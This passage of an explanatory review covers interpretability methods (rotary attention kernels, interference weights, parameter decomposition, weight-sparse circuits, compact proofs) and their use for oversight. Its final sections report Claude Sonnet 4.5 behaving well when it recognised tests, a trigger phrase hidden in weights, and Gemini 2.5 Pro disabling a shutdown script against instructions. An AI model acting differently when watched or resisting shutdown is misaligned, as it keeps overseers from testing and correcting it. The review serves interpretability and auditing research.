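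Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the sine part from one head at a time in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. Induction relies on a previous-token head, so damaging one should hurt induction. In each model, the most harmful removal was from one of the two heads with the strongest previous-token attention. In Pythia-410m, it raised the loss on repeated text from 0.52 to 2.24. For between 92% and 99% of heads, the removal had almost no effect.

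The sine part is also missing from W_QK, because sin ωτ is zero at τ = 0. An SVD or an eigenvalue count of that matrix can therefore miss what makes a head positional. Li trained small models with rotary encoding and forced W_QK to be symmetric. The models still learned previous-token heads, and their kernels looked the same as those of unconstrained models. Other small models, trained with a penalty that removed the sine part, took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction and then built a previous-token peak from cosines alone. A trained head may depend entirely on its sine part even though training could have found a solution without it.

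### Contents can move the peak

The phase φ_i depends on the contents of the two tokens. Turning the key arrows in the worked example by a further 1 and 0.5 radians would move the peak from distance 1 to distance 2. Changing the word at a given position can therefore change both how strongly a head responds and the distance at which it responds most.

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* that this mixing makes some tasks needlessly hard. They trained models to find, for example, the character three places to the left of "z" in a random string, which requires matching a character and counting places separately. The models reached 11% accuracy with rotary encoding and 95% with a variant called PoPE, in which contents set only the amplitudes and each frequency has a fixed phase. The gain in ordinary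 language modelling was much smaller, with perplexity in a 774-million-parameter model falling from 15.85 to 15.45. PoPE would also make heads easier to describe, since no word could shift a term's preferred distances, but widely used models have ordinary rotary encoding.

In those models, contents may vary less than the formula allows. *TriAttention* (2026) reports that in most heads, queries and keys cluster tightly around fixed averages before rotation, whatever the text. Putting these averages into the formula gives one kernel for the whole head. The researchers compared this kernel with the actual scores in three models, including all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation averaged above 0.5, with most heads around 0.6 to 0.9. Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, so the average kernel is useful as a first description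 of a head but is far from complete.

The kernel predicts which tokens a model will use later. *TriAttention* uses it to choose which keys to delete from memory during long calculations. Qwen3-8B solved 40.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems with all keys kept and 32.9% with this method. A method based on recent attention solved 17.5% with the same amount of memory as TriAttention.

Biases are another source of fixed contents. Some models add a constant vector to every query and key, so the score becomes

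(W_Q x_q + b_Q)^T R_τ (W_K x_k + b_K).

Multiplying this out gives a term, b_Q^T R_τ b_K, that depends only on distance. Rotation makes this term differ from key to key, so softmax doesn't cancel it as it would without rotation. A head can therefore use it to attend more to tokens at certain distances in any text.

### One matrix again

Methods such as SVD need a single matrix per head, but rotation supplies one for each distance. The original method of Franco and Crovella dealt with this by using position-specific matrices. For ACC++, Franco and colleagues moved the bias and the rotation into the token vectors instead. Let R_q and R_k be the rotations for the two tokens' positions, and let W_Q^+ and W_K^+ be pseudoinverses, which turn a query or key back into a residual stream vector that would produce it. The new token vectors are

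x̃_q = W_Q^+ R_q (W_Q x_q + b_Q) and x̃_k = W_K^+ R_k (W_K x_k + b_K).

Multiplying x̃_q by W_Q gives exactly the query the model uses, with its bias and rotation, because W_Q W_Q^+ is the identity when W_Q has full rank. The same holds for the key, so

s = x̃_q^T W_QK x̃_k,

and one SVD serves every position. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a note on the same construction, describes it as shifting and turning the tokens before projecting them. The calculation would be numerically unreliable if W_Q or W_K nearly erased some direction. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the ratio of largest to smallest singular value stayed below 1,000 and was usually far lower, which is safe.

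The drawback is that this moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the token vectors x̃. A feature that occurs at token 5 and again at token 50 becomes two different vectors, and a singular vector that detects one may miss the other.

Rotation also removes most of the arbitrariness in query and key weights. Mixing the query entries with M and the key entries with M^−T now leaves the scores unchanged only if

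M^T R_τ M^−T = R_τ for every distance τ.

M would fail this test if it swapped a fast pair with a slow one or stretched a pair along a single axis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that when all the frequencies differ, M can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 128 query entries, that leaves 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for an arbitrary matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds no other freedom except reordering the heads and mixing the entries of the values, which rotation doesn't affect. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for equivalent weights that are easier to compress, leaves the query-key side unchanged because so little freedom remains there.

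The remaining changes don't affect the product of two arrows' lengths or the angle between them. A kernel's amplitudes and phases are therefore properties of the head, unlike the length of a query arrow alone.

### The previous token and the last punctuation mark

The same mathematics applies to the small model's subcomponents. Taking the write directions u_c^h and u_c'^h of a query and a key subcomponent in head h as the fixed contents gives the pair a kernel of its own, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the static interaction strength:

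S_h(c, c', τ) = ε_c ε_c' |v_c| |v_c'| (u_c^h)^T R_τ u_c'^h.

The lengths of the read directions v_c and v_c' put all pairs on one scale. The signs ε (+1 or −1) are the signs the two readings usually have in the data. Each head has its own softmax, so to compare heads, the researchers subtract the head's average strength from each pair's strength and divide by the head's standard deviation. The result measures a pair's strength relative to others in the same head, but how much attention the pair receives still depends on the text.

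In the second attention layer, the largest query subcomponent is number 316 and the largest key subcomponent is number 329. They are also the most constant, with a causal importance above zero on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, as one would expect for attention to the previous token. The interaction is strongest in head L1H1, where about 60% of attention goes to the previous token. Most other heads in the layer have a weaker version of it.

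Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing each query subcomponent in turn over a set of prompts. Removing 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other made no visible difference. This test can't identify the keys involved, because it removes all of 316's pairings together. On individual prompts, however, subtracting only the term for 316 and 329 from the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. It is less clear why the model spreads this behaviour over several heads. Their OV maps overlap about as much as random ones would, which weakly suggests that the heads collect different information from the same neighbour.

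Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, most strongly at longer distances. Subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", and it matters on 16% of tokens. Since the query side is the same in both cases, the difference in distance must come from the angles of the key's arrows. As in the formula, neither token has a preferred distance by itself.

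The preferred distance also varies from head to head, because 316 and 119 write different directions in each:

| Head | Attention to punctuation through this pair |
|---|---|
| L1H0, L1H5 | a few tokens back |
| L1H1 | from a punctuation mark to itself |
| L1H2 | weak, and only very recent |
| L1H3 | unclear, apparently certain marks at short range |
| L1H4 | many tokens back |

Later layers could use the heads' combined output to determine what the last boundary was and roughly how far back it lies. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets and keep track of lists and quotations. They infer the ranges from the kernels and example prompts and report no ablation of key 119, so the evidence is weaker than for the previous-token pair.

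### Do slow frequencies carry content?

A pair with frequency 0.0001 turns by only 0.2 radians over 2,048 tokens, so its contribution hardly depends on distance. The fastest pair's contribution changes with every token of distance. This suggests that fast pairs handle position while slow pairs compare contents.

Barbero and colleagues found support for it in Gemma 7B in 2024. On average, query and key arrows were much longer in the slowest pairs. Two heads in the first layer used fast pairs unusually heavily, one to attend to the current token and the other to attend to the previous one. A third head used both fast and slow pairs. It used fast pairs to attend to the previous token if that token was an apostrophe, and otherwise seemed to use a slow pair to attend to the start of the text.

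They then trained models with 2 billion parameters in which some pairs didn't rotate at all:

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs did no harm, as expected if they carry content. But on Wikipedia, stopping the fastest quarter did no harm either, so the experiment only modestly supports the idea that the slowest and fastest pairs have different functions.

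Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, defined positional and symbolic heads exactly. A head is positional on a text if its scores stay at the same positions when the keys' contents swap positions, and symbolic if the scores move with the contents. They proved that a head can be both only if it scores all the other tokens equally. In Gemma-2-2B, they shuffled a list of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and examined each frequency in each head. Slow frequencies were mostly symbolic and moderately fast ones positional. The fastest looked like both, meaning that their attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that previous-token heads use the fastest pairs, but the method averages attention over blocks of text, and a block several tokens long would smooth out a pair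 that completes a rotation every six tokens.

They also trained one-head models with a single frequency. These models could not learn to return the symbol at a given position if the frequency was too low, or to look up a symbol by name if the frequency was too high. Finding the most recent copy of a symbol requires both, and the single-frequency models failed at it. Models with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair succeeded. *FASA* (2026) builds on a similar hypothesis, that a few frequencies in each head select tokens by content while the rest produce attention to recent tokens and sinks.

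Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object that a slow pair still measures distance, only more coarsely. A pair with frequency ω can rank distances unambiguously up to half a turn, or π/ω tokens. If the useful information lies within W tokens, the highest, and so most precise, frequency that can rank all distances in that range is π/W. To test this, they generated sequences of 4,096 noisy values in blocks that shared a hidden value, and trained small models to recall the value 16 places back. Although the task stayed the same, the models shifted to lower frequencies as the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The average frequency was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length. A preference for slow pairs could therefore reflect long-range structure in language rather than a separate channel for content.

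Wu and colleagues also measured frequency use more soundly than Barbero's team, who looked at the lengths of query and key arrows separately. Those lengths are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues used the squared product of the two lengths, which stays the same under any permitted change of basis. Even this product can mislead, because softmax cancels whatever a pair adds equally to every key's score.

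The most direct test so far compares attention after softmax. For each pair of each head in Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1, Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, first deleted the pair's contribution to the scores, then restored it without the rotation. If deleting the contribution changes attention but stopping the rotation doesn't, the pair compares contents, and if both change attention, it measures position. Many heads, especially those that retrieve information from far back, depended on the contents of pairs below a band of fairly low frequencies but hardly on their rotation. In and above that band, the rotation mattered. Many heads used both ranges. A single pair can also both compare contents and measure position. Phi-1's slow pair, for example, holds down distant scores and singles out the two tokens that the head uses as attention sinks.

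The boundary between the ranges moves with the length of the training texts. In models that Shi and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, it lay at pairs that take roughly 2,650 to 4,080 tokens to complete a rotation, even when they changed the base from 10,000 to a million. Training on 4,096 tokens moved it to about 6,280. A pair is therefore "slow" relative to the length of the texts the model learned from. The pair with frequency 0.0001 barely turns in 2,048 tokens, but it completes two rotations over 128,000, so a comparison of contents that relied on the pair staying still would fail.

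A kernel gives a score at any distance, even one that never occurred in training. Shi and colleagues trained two models on texts of 2,048 tokens, one with ordinary rotary encoding and one in which the pairs at and below the boundary didn't rotate. They hid a piece of information in texts twice as long and tested whether each model could find it. On three versions of this test, the ordinary model found it 0.2%, 11.0% and 2.8% of the time, and the altered model 98.2%, 83.2% and 26.6%. The altered model still failed at some lengths between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, including around 3,000, possibly because the faster pairs had also adapted to the training length.

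## How can an explanation read from weights be wrong?

Weights give a connection strength for every pair of features, including pairs that never occur together in any text, just as a positional kernel covers distances absent from training. Some of these connections are interference, a useless by-product of overlapping feature directions.

Suppose a network has to copy three features through a residual stream with two dimensions. As in the earlier example, it writes them 120 degrees apart, and it reads each one along the same direction. The connection from a feature to an output is the dot product of their directions:

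| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the three 1s are useful. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, the other two outputs receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. If features 1 and 2 are active together, their outputs are 0.5 instead of 1. When the two never occur together, this error never happens, so removing the connection would not lower the training loss. Someone reading the weights could still conclude that the network uses feature 1 to suppress feature 2.

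Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They measured how much removing each connection would raise the loss, then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful connections matched across the two networks, but the interference was unrelated. In this simple case, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. In a harder network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and useless connections were the same size, as they seem to be in real models. Olah and colleagues call all these results preliminary.

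Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of weights giving a wrong explanation in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. About 331 million connections link its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

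### Weighting connections by data

One remedy is to rank connections by what they do on real text. Turner and colleagues call their measure effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a is the vector of amounts the connection adds to each possible next token's score, p is the vector of the model's probabilities for those tokens, and E is the average over a large sample of text. For example, adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.001 gives ½ × 0.001 × 0.999 × 2², or about 0.002. Adding only 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives about 0.026, so the smaller connection is 13 times as effective. A connection between features that never occur together has an effectiveness of zero.

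By this measure, the connection from "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the best ones from "IN", which lead to capital-letter endings such as "T" and "E". Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Some harmful connections are effective too, however. For a feature that responds to French word endings, the ranking lowered connections to Arabic letters, which are useless, but left other harmful connections among the useful ones.

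Interference is only part of what makes the weights hard to read. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 48% lowered the loss on average, so even a filter that removed all interference would leave tens of millions of connections to explain in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues conclude that a different choice of features would help more than a better filter.

Useful connections can also mislead when two routes cancel. One feature in the same model fires on line breaks, but its largest direct inputs come from token positions. Attention brings in nearly opposite position signals, so the direct and attention inputs add up to almost a constant. Instead, attention to signs of computer code activates the feature, and strong negative connections from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on those tokens.

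Weighting by data can also discard connections that matter only on rare inputs. Turner and colleagues averaged over 537 million tokens, and keeping the top 30% of connections meant discarding those below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A connection with an effect of 0.1 on only one token in a billion averages 10⁻¹⁰, so the filter would discard it, as it would a connection that responds only to a trigger phrase absent from the sample. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference, but say that this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

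### Parts that only reproduce the answers

Parameter decomposition faces a different problem, because made-up parts can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table with one invented component for each training text and a final component that corrects the total. Anyone could build this table without looking inside the model, yet it reproduces the outputs perfectly.

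The smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the table has one component of 2 for each input and a final component of −4, which add up to the model's weight of 2. On the input 3, the component for 3 gives the correct output of 6, and the other components are supposedly not needed.

If the other components are unneeded, removing any combination of them should leave the output unchanged, even when one stays in place. With the components for 3 and 5 both switched on, the weight is 4 and an input of 3 gives 12 instead of 6, so the table fails this test. A single component of 2 that every input needs would pass.

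The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one text and a second set explains the output on another. If unneeded components are harmless in any combination, the two sets together still give the right output on both texts. A researcher could then build an account of the whole model from many small ones.

VPD itself meets this requirement only in part. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful masks on a batch of 128 texts, using the same mask settings for every text. They then measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the original ones:

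| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the probability of a typical token that the original model predicts falls to about 44% of its former value. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is higher than this, so its predictions are worse than uniform guessing.

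Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict. In a model with superposition, inactive parts still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in size. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a sum of about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, even though no part was doing anything useful on that text.

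They also argue that someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter in biology texts, and that this choice is very unlikely to align with the noise on some other text. A decomposition might then be good enough if it survives the removals people actually make. The test is also somewhat too strict, because it can remove half of a mechanism that VPD has split into two rank-one pieces.

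Some of the fragility is excusable for these reasons, but probably not all of it. One set of mask settings caused the damage across 128 texts, which is hard to attribute to noise in any particular text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how robust explanations of single texts must be before they can be combined.

### A 14-part graph and a 158-part graph

The choice of masks also affects how simple the explanation of a single prediction looks. Given "< u , v", the small model that completes "The princess lost" predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. They found a graph of 14 parts when they masked each subcomponent by its importance, which switches off the unneeded ones. The graph grew to 158 parts when they also required the prediction to hold under the most harmful masks.

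The 14-part graph predicts ">" correctly under the first rule and fails completely under the second. Its parts are important, since removing two of them from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046. The graph is wrong because it leaves out most of the computation.

An experiment on the second attention layer shows how misleading the simple rule can be. The researchers removed the subcomponents that write this layer's output at "v":

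| Where they removed them | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| 158-part graph, harmful masks | 0.021 |
| 158-part graph, simple masks | about 1.000 |

A researcher who used only simple masks would conclude that the layer doesn't matter, although the model can't make the prediction without it.

The princess sentence gives the same result. A graph of six parts gives "her" a probability of 0.895, above the model's 0.586, because it omits the parts that make other words more likely. Under harmful masks, that probability falls below 0.0005. With a 150-part graph, it is 0.443 under such masks, which is still below the model's 0.586, so even this graph is incomplete.

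### Why an attribution graph can't be run

Even a complete list of parts doesn't explain how they combine. An attribution graph for VPD's parts gives each connection a number:

attribution = (gradient) × (reading of the earlier part) × (its causal importance).

The gradient is the rate at which the later part changes when the earlier part changes slightly. To predict what happens after a large change, or on a different text, a researcher needs the function that connects the two parts.

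A neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 5) outputs 3 when both inputs are 4. Both gradients are 1, so gradient times input gives each input an attribution of 4. Removing either input lowers the output by only 3, because the ReLU stops it at zero. If both inputs are 1, both attributions are zero. A reader couldn't tell from these numbers that the neuron is active only when its inputs total more than 5.

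Softmax can cause much larger errors. Suppose a pair of features adds 10 to one token's score and the only other token scores 0. The first token gets 0.99995 of the attention, and a small change in its score hardly affects that share. The gradient method gives the pair a contribution of about 0.0005, but removing the pair would cut the share by about 0.5.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured how well gradients predict the effect of replacing the output of a whole attention head or MLP layer with its average. In five small models trained on bracket sequences, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. In Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, the correlation was 0.05. Replacing a whole head or layer's output is a drastic change, so gradients may predict the effects of smaller changes better. Averaging the gradient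 along the path from the average output to the actual one raised Pythia's correlation to 0.98. This method matches the measured effect almost by construction, so it improves the estimate of a head or layer's influence without showing what it computes.

In a VPD graph, the steps into W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_up are close to linear, since the inputs to these matrices are sums of earlier parts' outputs. The steps into W_O and W_down are difficult because they come after softmax and the neurons, respectively. One neuron can depend on every active subcomponent of W_up at once.

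Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two subcomponents of W_up strongly affect the same neurons on the same tokens. In the first layer, most pairs overlap little. Many of the large overlaps are between related subcomponents or involve a few that interact with almost everything. The second layer has many more large overlaps, and they suggest VPD may have decomposed that layer badly. The estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether the overlaps change the model's output.

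### Several explanations of the same behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the alternatives. Raw weights fail this test because a model can use different internal coordinates without changing its outputs. Let R be a rotation of the residual stream, and suppose the model uses Rx wherever it used x before. The QK form and the feature directions become

W_QK' = R W_QK R^T and d_i' = R d_i.

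The strength of a feature pair is then

d_i'^T W_QK' d_j' = d_i^T R^T R W_QK R^T R d_j = d_i^T W_QK d_j,

since R^T R is the identity. Every entry of the matrix may have changed, but the feature pairs have kept their strengths, and the eigenvalues are also the same.

McCann found that separately trained models differ largely by a rotation of their activations. The experiment used nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of text, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. The rotations looked completely random.

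Models from different training runs may differ by more than a rotation of the residual stream. In the bracket models, McCann predicted the effect of each component in one model from its counterpart in another, and the correlations with the measured effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. Rotating the residual stream wouldn't change the effect of removing a whole head, so these models may also divide the work differently among their components. A correct description of what each head does in one model could then be wrong for a model from another training run.

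A single model's weights can also be ambiguous. Olah and colleagues imagine a network that has to double each of two features. It stores them in one dimension, as +1 and −1, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. A method that splits weights finds one part, while a list of features suggests two operations. Both descriptions match every output, and training a second network wouldn't help choose between them. Some of VPD's subcomponents do different things for positive and negative readings and may be examples of this ambiguity.

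Olah and colleagues are tempted to count one part here, but find this less natural when features share a weight only partly. Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's weights are a simple sum of parts, and they suspect that this may often be untrue of small models. Preferring simple explanations could settle some of these cases. Bushnaq and colleagues do this, but say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

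### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model with fewer connections instead of simplifying a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

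They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they replaced as many parts of the model as possible with their average activations while keeping performance above a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps. The first MLP layer computes one signal that is positive for both kinds of quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The head's query is constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies that mark's type to the end of the string. The four parts that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few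 enough to check by hand.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. This rule should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the intact model closes long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment causes the opposite error.

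Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than the circuits' small size. The test that produced the circuits holds everything outside them at one fixed setting, and VPD's 14-part graph passed a similar test. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms the task. But the 14-part graph also contains parts whose removal severely harms its task, so passing both tests doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and readable yet unfaithful to the model.

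These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but makes predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

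To learn about ordinary models, researchers trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon.

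*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of these code models and in a model trained on children's stories. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

### Proving how well a model works

A proof can cover every possible input, including the rare ones that averages over data miss. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tries such proofs on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The paper aims to turn this explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy with as little computation as possible.

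Wherever the explanation is silent, the proof has to assume the worst. The table gives the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

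The second proof works because softmax takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third proof uses more of the explanation. Since the head gives small numbers little attention, the proof groups them and assumes the worst case among them.

The last two rows differ in how they handle parts that depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part of a model subtracts y from a score and another adds y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their combined effect is always 0, but adding the worst case of each part separately gives −10. A proof that uses the shared dependence avoids much of this underestimate. In these two rows, using it doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

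The guarantee can therefore measure how good an explanation is. Among the proofs that replace the head's QK form with a single pair of directions, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which that pair was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any method, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee and a simpler one should need less computation.

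The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. The QK form in these models is a product of embedding, query and key matrices, each of which is close to a rank-one matrix. A proof that simplifies all of them and assumes the errors combine in the worst way overestimates the error by orders of magnitude, which makes the guarantee useless. VPD's adversarial search also makes small errors add up when it removes only the noise that cancels the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests estimating the typical error instead of the worst case, but the result would then no longer be guaranteed for every input.

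## Which unit of explanation should oversight rely on?

A guarantee for every possible input is the most demanding thing anyone could ask of an explanation, and people who oversee AI systems often need less. Someone watching a model at work needs an early warning, while someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which weights produce it. The right unit of explanation depends on the task:

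| Task | What the explanation has to provide | Most suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a running model | a cheap signal on every token | feature direction |
| Auditing before release | problems nobody thought to look for, and a check that the tests are valid | feature directions, with feature pairs to explain the important ones |
| Finding the cause of an incident | what would have made the model act differently | whole computation, rerun with changes, then heads and feature pairs |
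| Removing a behaviour | the weights that produce it, and what else depends on them | weight subcomponent |
| Assurance about untested inputs | a rule that holds for a whole class of inputs | whole computation |

For the last two tasks, the choice of unit rests mostly on principle and on experiments with small models.

### The case for weights

The main argument for relying on weights is that they also cover inputs nobody has run. Turner and colleagues therefore see weights as the natural starting point for the ambitious goal of reading a network like a computer program.

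Suppose a head's QK form contains the term 10 t s^T, where t and s are unit feature directions orthogonal to all others. The head attends strongly from any token with t to any token with s. If t represents a trigger phrase that never appears in the auditors' texts, this term adds exactly zero to every score they observe. Nothing in those texts would train a sparse dictionary to include t, but the matrix still contains the term.

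Activations also depend on the choice of texts. If every French text in a sample is formal, a dictionary could learn a single "formal French" feature, even if the weights process language and tone separately. That feature would be misleading on informal French.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that transcoders and similar methods replace a layer with simpler functions of a different kind, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. In their view, researchers therefore struggle to change a model predictably by editing its weights, or to predict how it will behave on a different kind of text from the one they studied.

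However, the information in the weights is hard to find. A dictionary of 16,384 features gives 268 million feature pairs per head. If interference made one pair in a million look important, an auditor would have 268 false leads in each head. The trigger would be hidden among them, if the dictionary included it. Ranking the pairs by their effect on ordinary text would discard the trigger along with the false leads.

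VPD also depends on data. It estimates which subcomponents matter from ordinary text, so its estimates could be wrong on unusual text. It assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that without this modularity, nobody could split a network into separate functional units.

### Are neurons good enough?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes a main reason for training dictionaries, the view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. According to the essay, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons in 2023, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

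On this view, many neurons that seem to mix concepts have only spread from one concept to neighbouring concepts. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If Cammarata is right, overseers could use a model's own units without training a second network. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

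Readable neurons also wouldn't explain where attention heads attend, and the connections between neurons in different layers would still include interference.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that could determine whether artificial general intelligence goes well. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real goal. In one task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

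Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey derived a steering vector from the activations x_1 and x_2 on one pair of contrasting prompts, and then subtracted it while the model ran:

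v = x_1 − x_2, and x' = x − αv,

where α sets the strength. With the model's awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector. A single direction was enough because the auditors didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. They had to choose the direction carefully, though, because several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without bringing out the bad behaviour. An auditor who had used one of those could have concluded that the 0% was genuine.

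Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. The team says it learned far more from testing them on proxy tasks. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn things. They were better at revealing things researchers hadn't expected, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset works better otherwise.

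Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

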